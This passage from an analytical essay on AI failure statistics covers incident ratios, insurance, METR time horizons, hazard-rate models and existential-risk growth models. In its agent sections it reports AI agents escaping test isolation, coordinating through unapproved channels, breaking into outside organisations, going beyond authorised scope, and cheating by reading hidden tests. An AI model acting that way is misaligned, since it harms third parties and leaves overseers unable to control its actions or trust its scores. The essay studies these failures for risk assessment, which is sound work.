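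Their explanation for the persistence is more convincing than the dating. Nobody can recall software that thousands of people have already copied, whereas regulators can suspend a fleet of robotaxis. A lasting problem is therefore plausible, but this doesn't show that each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on deepfake scams and declined to give a verdict. Scammers don't report how often they try, and failed attempts leave no record. Forecasts are just as uncertain. Abraham and colleagues fitted three models to the same counts, and these predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

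### A ratio for all frontier AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempts to give frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, a measure like deaths per mile for cars. It divides an index of incidents by an index of use. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurance for AI.

The incident index is the average of four series, each set to 1 in 2023 where data allow. The first counts relevant cases in the AI Incident Database, and the second counts lawsuits over generative AI, of which there were 173 in three years. The other two come from OpenAI and Anthropic and combine figures such as content removed, accounts banned and reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. The usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily messages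 to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which has double weight.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 value if any one series is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.8 | 2.5 to 5.9 |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.3 | 15.1 to 33.6 |
| Incidents relative to use | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.31 |

Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years, or more than half each year. By comparison, a passenger's risk of dying on an airliner has fallen by about 7% a year. Such a fast improvement would be remarkable, which is a good reason to check the measurements carefully.

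The result uses only three yearly points, so Trout and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant trend. The starting year is also incomplete, because Anthropic has no usable figures for 2023 and most of OpenAI's begin in 2024. If we leave out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, the ratio rises sharply, partly because of these gaps, according to Trout and colleagues. The fall therefore depends on at least one of those two series, and both need people to write up each case. A few hundred volunteers and journalists, or a few thousand lawyers, can't do 19 times as much work after two years. If the share of failures recorded also fell by 80%, the failure rate did not fall at all. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown.

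The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures fell by about 12% relative to messages. This may understate the improvement, because a company records more misuse as it gets better at detecting it, and many of the recorded actions prevented harm. At the other extreme, cases in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% over two years relative to business spending on models. Incidents per use probably fell, given how fast use has grown, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

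### Rarer failures and larger losses

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses are growing even as incidents per use decline. The best-known case in 2022 was a dispute worth less than $1,000 over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot had invented. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, saying that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also sued over deaths, and Trout and colleagues expect that some of those cases could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

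These cases are only examples, and another choice would give a flatter trend. Williams and Scurrell mention a finance employee who transferred $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The largest loss on record also tends to grow because there are more incidents. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, like the costs of nuclear accidents, the typical largest of n losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α). With α = 1, the 3.8-fold rise in the incident index would make the largest loss about 3.8 times bigger, even if individual incidents were no more harmful.

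Two other arguments for heavier losses don't depend on the choice of cases. In experimental studies, AI systems' capabilities have improved faster than their reliability, so people can hand over more consequential work before the systems are dependable enough for it. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

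Even if the incident rate per use fell to a fifth of its 2023 level, harm per use would have risen if the average loss per incident grew more than fivefold. Nobody has measured that average loss, so a lower incident rate isn't enough to tell whether AI became less harmful per use.

Insurers still have to set a price. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, yet only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which leaves customers to bear the loss.

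Past claims are a poor guide to the price of AI insurance because the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. Three years of claims would then span nine doublings, or a roughly 500-fold increase in task length. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test a customer's AI system before selling a policy and to base the premium on how much the customer uses it.

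Testing would also help insurers choose their customers. In Victorian Britain, careful boiler owners were the ones who paid for inspection, but Trout and colleagues fear that AI insurance will attract careless firms instead. An insurer that can't distinguish careful firms from careless ones has to charge both an average price, and the careful firms may find it too high and leave.

Insurance against heavy-tailed losses costs more, even when the expected loss is the same, because the insurer must hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. If one loss can exceed all the others combined, selling more policies may add more risk than premium. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. For those, they propose catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer for the developers of frontier models,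 and government guarantees.

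## AI agents: fewer ordinary failures, worse possible ones

An AI agent uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person has to act on it, but an agent acts on its own mistakes. In 2024, for example, an agent with access to a user's computer changed the computer's settings until it no longer worked. In 2026, agents broke into the computers of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test.

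In this section, an ordinary failure is a task the agent doesn't complete. A severe failure is an agent's attack on a computer system it had no permission to access. This is a low threshold for severity, because some break-ins do little damage, but it is close to what both the safety tests and the incident reports record.

### The length of task an agent can complete

The best-known measure of ordinary failure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish such tasks several times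 faster than people do.

METR (2026) published horizons on its original suite of 170 tasks and on a larger suite of 228:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, larger suite (minutes) | 95% interval, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
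| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

On METR's larger task suite, the time horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She doesn't take the number literally, since its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

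A longer horizon means fewer failures on a task of fixed length, but agents don't necessarily fail less often in use, because people give them longer tasks as they improve. If users always picked tasks exactly as long as the 50% horizon, agents would fail half the time however capable they became.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success is then

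success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If a task is twice as long, the success rate is squared. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and an agent that failed at any one of them could not recover.

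The formula has only one free parameter, so it gives a testable prediction that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's first estimates were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought that was close enough, given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the formula much less well. From its 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is very uncertain, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, but even at 110 minutes the formula would predict 35. The measured 80% horizon is also uncertain, so this is strong evidence against the formula but not quite a refutation.

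Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon less than doubled, so progress was much slower for anyone who needed dependable work. This difference in growth may not have lasted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a 2026 essay otherwise critical of METR's chart, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026.

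Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A later analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k:

success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Every model had a k below 1, usually near 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Ord found this persuasive in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and noted that k has hardly changed as models have improved. On this reading, newer models fail less often at every stage of a task, but they haven't become better at long tasks relative to short ones.

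The choice of curve matters most for work that must be reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, a constant hazard rate gives a 99% horizon of 4.6 minutes, whereas a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 17 seconds. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, partly because a few broken tasks would distort them.

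### Tasks that fail every time

METR's curves can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because they compare different tasks, not different stages of the same one. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so its successes on longer tasks come mainly from the easy kind. The 50% horizon for the mixture is about 112 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 21, a ratio of 0.19. A single curve fitted to all the tasks would show a falling hazard rate, even though the rate doesn't fall within any task.

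Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves more generally that a Weibull fit with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ.

Running the same task more than once helps to distinguish these cases. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task twice in a row should equal the chance of completing one equally tricky 60-minute task, because the total hazard is the same. If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, two fresh starts are riskier than one long run, so the single task with the same chance of success is longer than 60 minutes. If the hazard rate rises, that task is shorter than 60 minutes.

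For the most capable models in METR's data, the matching task was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Zhao's intervals exclude a falling or constant hazard rate for all five such models in the original release, even when the analysis uses only pairs of runs launched at different times. In the larger suite, they do so for only three of the five models that allow this comparison, and for none of ten models when the analysis keeps only tasks that METR timed with people.

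Zhao notes that the hazard rate may rise because errors accumulate, but the same pattern would appear if tasks' difficulty for agents increased faster than the time people need to complete them. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because METR never observes one task at several lengths. I think the falling hazard rate that convinced Ord is now unproven, and a rising one isn't established either.

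In repeated runs, an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently at a given task. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs of equally long tasks were independent. For example, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

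This limits how much repetition can improve reliability. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, three attempts would include at least one success 88% of the time. With the split that METR describes, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, the figure is about 63%. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem in programs written by separate teams. Those programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and copies of one model have even more in common.

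### Failure on real work

METR's tasks are tidy. They come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Jobs inside a company seldom do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from late 2026, estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time needed | Success, March 2026 | Success, October 2026 | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
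| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

Success at least doubled in seven months, but agents still failed at most of these tasks. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first. If the hazard rate were constant, their success rate would be about the square of the first row's, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were 13% and 35%, so the longer tasks went better than predicted, as in METR's data. Differences between tasks could explain this too.

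*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to estimate the length of real work tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply. The OpenAI figure has already been adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Even if the comparison is off by a factor of three, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on benchmark tasks of several hours can't be trusted to do so on real work of the same length.

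*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon work in November. The new test suite has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train them on such tasks by rewarding correct results.

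### The same ability applied to harm

An agent that can complete a ten-hour assignment can probably also complete a ten-hour attack, if it sets out on one. The two published horizons for each model are enough to draw METR's curve, success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), and read off both ends of it:

| Model | 50% and 80% horizons (minutes) | Failure on a 30-minute task | Success on a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
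| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 and 15 | 34% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 and 27 | 21% | 39% |

The failure rate on the short task fell by more than a third, which any user would welcome. Success on the long task more than quadrupled. If the long task is an attack, the old model's unreliability was a kind of safeguard, and the new model has lost much of it. (The last column is rough, because METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and breaking into a defended system isn't much like a benchmark task.)

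The chance of a completed attack is therefore a product:

completed attacks per run = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Developers try to train models to attempt attacks less often, while general progress makes attempts more likely to succeed. Suppose an older model attempts an attack in 60% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while a newer model attempts one in only 30% of runs but nearly always succeeds. Attempts have halved, but successful attacks have risen from 6% of runs to almost 30%.

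Two tests from September 2026 ranked GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, but they measured different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra. The Next Web reported that this version completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

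AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model would score worse even if it attempted no more of them. OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring attempts. But ability can't be the whole explanation, since a model that never went out of scope would have scored zero in AISI's test too. Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test evidently didn't carry over to AISI's. OpenAI also designed its test after a real incident, so its developers knew what kind of mistake to prevent.

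Neither percentage is a forecast for ordinary use. AISI's attack took place entirely in simulation, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off, whereas the released model refuses advanced hacking requests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI also recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs on the live internet (8%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 15%), though an unsanctioned action can be much milder than an attack.

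Agents also break rules in tests that have nothing to do with security. METR (2026), in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs the model got hold of hidden tests or of code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on whether METR treated such runs as successes, so METR's measure of capability had become hard to separate from its measure of misconduct. (The evaluation took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text.)

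Anthropic says its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than past models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. Even if that holds in practice, the number of attempts would return to its old level once people used the model about seven times as much as they used past models.

Tests that find no attacks can't rule out rare ones. METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model. If none of them contained an attack, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.3% per run with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 3,000 attacks in a million runs.

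### The incidents of 2026

The largest known incident began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and believed it had isolated them. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, which makes the incident an extreme case of the cheating METR had reported in June.

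On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, malicious code from one of the models ran on 15 computer systems. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident involving Anthropic's models in early September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

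| Incident | When it happened | Known scale | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 700 agents, one company | Victim disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Three organisations, 15 systems | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents, US government websites | Summer | Several sites | Late September |
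| OpenAI agent in a training run | 20 September | One agent, an outside chatbot | Within about five days |

The incident in the last row falls below this section's threshold for a severe failure because the agent only got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to another company's chatbot. It resembles the near misses that aviation and nuclear regulators collect.

Delays in disclosure ranged from days to more than three months. Hugging Face was quick because it was the victim and could see the attack. Anthropic did not disclose its earliest cases, from April, until ten days after OpenAI had traced the July attack to its own agents. Anthropic may have found them by rechecking old tests once it knew what to look for. If so, the apparent cluster of incidents in July partly reflects better searching, and other developers may have older cases they have not found.

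In the cases where the circumstances are known, the agents were being tested or trained rather than used by customers, whereas failures of cars, aircraft and chatbots mostly happen to users. Developers test the newest models before customers use them, often with the safeguards removed to measure the models' full ability. The relevant measure of exposure is therefore the number of test and training runs in which agents could reach the internet. Without that number, the table can't show whether agents became more dangerous per run during 2026.

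Explaining an incident takes more than a news report. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed sorting the causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as training data, reward and the software around the model;
- contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and misleading information;
- cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request.

Investigators need the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of its tools to tell these causes apart. Public incident databases rarely include any of this because developers regard it as sensitive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did examine the agents' reasoning, which is why there is an account of their apparent motive. Based on public information, the attack had at least a contextual cause (the isolation didn't work) and probably a system one, if training had rewarded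 high scores regardless of how the agents got them.

### Seven hundred agents, one failure

The failures of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack were correlated. The agents were doing the same test behind the same faulty isolation, and they were exchanging messages, so when one found a way forward, the others could learn of it. A statistician who treated each agent as an independent failure would put the expected number between about 650 and 750, but that range is too narrow because it ignores these links.

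There is a standard correction for observations that come in a group. If the outcomes of any two members have correlation ρ, then n of them carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. For 1,200 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective number to about ten. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to two. Nobody has measured the correlation within this group, but agents that coordinate an attack must have a high one, so the incident is much closer to one failure than to 700. By the interval for a single event, the expected number of such attacks over the same amount of testing could be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6.

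The same question arose at Fukushima, but counting one accident or three there changed the estimated rate only modestly. With agents, the choice changes the count by a factor of 700, and the factor could be larger next time because a developer can start more copies of a model in minutes.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to count. Three organisations suffered break-ins, but if a single configuration mistake exposed all of them, they count as one failure of the test set-up. Adding Hugging Face and the fourth case from September gives between three and five independent break-ins up to then. The 95% intervals for three and five, 0.6 to 8.8 and 1.6 to 11.7, largely overlap, so choosing between those counts matters much less than choosing between one and 700.

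The number of agents still affects severity. Seven hundred agents can try more approaches at once than one can, and they can continue when some of them fail. Larger groups also make any rare tendency more dangerous. If one agent in 1,000 would start an attack unprompted, a group of 1,200 has a 70% chance of containing at least one such agent, and the others may follow it. A test that runs agents one at a time would estimate the one-in-1,000 rate correctly but miss the added risk from running them as a group.

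### Pauses, fixes and the next incident

Both companies responded by stopping part of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and stopped its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI also moved people into safety research. It says the working time it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, rising faster after the Hugging Face attack.

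GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September. On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run, the agent in the last row of the table got past its restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

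This sequence resembles the Comet's return to service in 1954, when another aircraft broke up because nobody had found the actual cause. The harm in September 2026 was far smaller. The failure of one set of internet restrictions shows that the earlier repairs had not closed every route out, but it doesn't prove that they were useless.

OpenAI then cancelled the public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision to safety concerns, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never went out of scope in its new test. If both reports are right, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra didn't carry over reliably to the next version. Littlewood and Strigini's caution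 about old versions of software is especially relevant here, because developers replace these models every few months.

A pause reduces the number of severe failures while it lasts because agents are used less, but it lowers the failure rate afterwards only if the developer uses the time to find and fix the cause. Agent use can also recover quickly. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, though some of that rise may be a rebound from the late September pause. If use kept growing at that pace, it would cancel out an 85% cut in attempts per use in about four months.

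## Models in which the danger rises and then falls

In this section, a severe failure means an existential catastrophe, which is the extinction of humanity or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. None has occurred, so researchers have to rely on models to study whether technology makes one more or less likely. The models of AI discussed later use a slightly different threshold, an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

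In several of these models the hazard rate rises and then falls, as road deaths per head did in countries that grew richer. It falls for different reasons in different models, and those reasons largely determine whether slowing down would help.

### Why a richer society buys more safety

Economists call a rise followed by a fall a Kuznets curve. They have looked for one in pollution, on the theory that countries accept dirty air for the sake of growth while they are poor and pay to clean it up once they are rich. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same idea to existential risk.

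In their model, technology is a single number, A, which grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner decides what share x of that maximum they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production or by paying for early detection of pandemics. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α is above zero, and β is larger than both α and 1. Better technology raises the hazard rate and giving up consumption lowers it. In the paper's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level instead, x halves and the hazard rate is 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. The assumption that β exceeds α means people can always buy safety in this way. Without it, they could avoid a catastrophe only by letting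 consumption fall towards zero.

How much the planner gives up depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more unit is divided by 2^γ. With γ at 1.5, giving up 1% of consumption hurts about 29% less than it did before the doubling. The future also becomes more valuable as people grow richer. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, giving up some consumption becomes worthwhile, and the hazard rate starts to fall.

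Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ:

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Zero |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

In the middle row, the hazard rate approaches zero, but so slowly that its sum over time grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

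They set today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and start their simulation in 1949. The hazard rate peaks at just under 0.2% a year around 2049. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. From today onwards, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. More than nine-tenths of that hazard comes after the peak, while the hazard rate is falling. These numbers illustrate the model and are not a forecast, and some were chosen partly to make the curve easy to see.

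### Why faster growth can lower the total

Cumulative hazard is usually a sum over years, but it can also be a sum over levels of technology:

cumulative hazard = sum over levels of (hazard rate at that level × time spent there)

If people pass through every level twice as fast, they spend half as long at each, and the cumulative hazard halves. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard rate is higher just after the leap, so people at the time might reasonably think it had made them less safe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same tradeoff in an early version of the theory, where faster progress makes each year more dangerous but reduces the number of dangerous years.

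Stopping is the worst choice in this model. If technology stayed at today's level with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be 37% over 1,000 years and under 1% over 5,000. Growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to be more careful now. (If γ is below 1, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and faster growth can bring it sooner.)

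The analysis so far assumes that danger comes from having a technology, but it could also come from developing one, as when an experiment goes wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include this risk by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way, so speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when they happen together, so faster progress raises the total risk.

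The planner's response changes this threshold. Once people have begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the numbers above. The limit is this high only if safety measures protect against many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. According to the paper, it wouldn't apply to equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

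### From "faster is safer" to a safest speed

The theory has become more cautious over time. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* alone, and a 2019 Marginal Revolution post with the same title reprinted its abstract. Danger already rises and then falls in that version, "with moderate parameters", but the outcome depends on whether risk falls, rises or rises very rapidly as the economy grows. The 2024 version concludes that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly or if speed itself is dangerous enough.

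In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* turned to the question of which speed is safest. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business site, quotes the condition behind this conclusion: if faster experimentation raises the hazard rate more than proportionally, the safest speed can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

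An invented example shows how little this implies about today's speed. Suppose existing technology adds 0.1% a year to the hazard rate, and progress at v times today's speed adds another 0.1% × v². Development that takes 100 years at today's speed would take 100/v years, so its cumulative hazard is 0.1 × (1/v + v). That is 0.20 at today's speed and 0.25 at either half or double, so today's speed is the safest. If progress adds four times as much hazard, the total is 0.50 at today's speed and 0.40 at half of it, so slowing down is safer. The safest speed is positive in both cases. 2PM infers that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but that would follow only if progress is now slower than the safest speed.

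In the 2024 version, growth lowers risk largely because it leads people to severely restrict dangerous technologies sooner, so the theory does not count against regulation.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary dangerous period, but he isn't convinced. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), Thorstad has three doubts about the 2020 version.

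In the 2020 model, the hazard rate rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector, so a society can make itself safer by moving workers from the consumption sector to the safety sector. Thorstad's main objection is that the most worrying risks come from technology, not consumption. The danger from engineered diseases, for example, grows with the ability to make them, whether or not people buy more goods.

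One defence of tying the risk to production is that knowledge does no damage until somebody uses it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* points out that a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons and never build any, which makes the assumption more reasonable than it looks. But it also expresses doubt that a nuclear weapon can be treated as a consumption good.

The 2024 version largely removes this objection because technology enters the hazard equation directly and raises the hazard rate at any given x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism.

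The 2024 model does less to address Thorstad's doubt that extra effort can always improve safety. He gives the example of asteroids. Current technology can reduce the danger only a little, and the means to deflect an asteroid could also send one towards Earth. The model rules out such cases by assuming that β exceeds α. It also represents technology as a single number, so it can't represent a case in which the means to engineer a disease arrive ten years before the vaccine.

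Thorstad also doubts that real governments would behave like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this matters. Suppose, as in their example, that safety policy improves on a fixed schedule regardless of technology, dividing the hazard rate by (1 + t)² after t years. If technology and its dangers grow as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative hazard comes to 2. If they grow as (1 + t)^0.9, it comes to 10, and with an exponent of 1 or more it has no limit. Faster growth is worse in this case, so the disagreement is mostly about whether policy speeds up when technology does. Steamboats had been exploding for decades before the inspection law of 1852, which suggests that policy can respond, but late.

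### Where the cost of safe AI might peak

Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, and a reader of Harris's summary complained that this possibility is the main reason many people expect the period to end. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the "safety tax", the extra amount developers must spend to make an AI system safe, is highest at an intermediate level of capability.

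He thinks systems about as clever as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a leading research laboratory in secret. They might hide inside an AI company and steer its work, but the company could search for signs of this and would control the hardware. Much more capable systems would be extremely dangerous if built badly, but by then researchers would probably have learned how to build them well. They might move from early designs that need constant oversight to later ones that are safe by construction.

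Systems moderately better than people fall between the two. They are powerful enough to be very dangerous but not yet well understood. At this stage, AI might also automate capability research much faster than safety research, because capability is easier to score, while safety research may need a kind of judgement that is hard to test. AI can speed up work on its own successors, whereas better solar panels do little to help anyone invent the next ones. How much work it takes to make AI safe therefore depends on which kind of research speeds up first.

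Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this, and a new way of building AI could make the earlier safety lessons obsolete. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 also weakens the lower end of his argument. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after the victim had disclosed it, which suggests that companies don't search their own systems as well as he assumes, although the attack was nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

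Danger also need not peak when the cost of safety does. The hazard rate might stay low throughout if every developer paid the full cost, but if they paid a fixed amount, it would be highest when their spending fell furthest short of what was required. Cotton-Barratt advises preparing the political agreements early, so that developers can afford a high safety tax when they need to.

### When waiting reveals the danger

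Waiting adds risk in the growth models because dangerous technology already exists, but it can be worthwhile if people learn in the meantime. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied such a case in 2024. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises their result as gradual adoption when society learns about a technology's risks over time.

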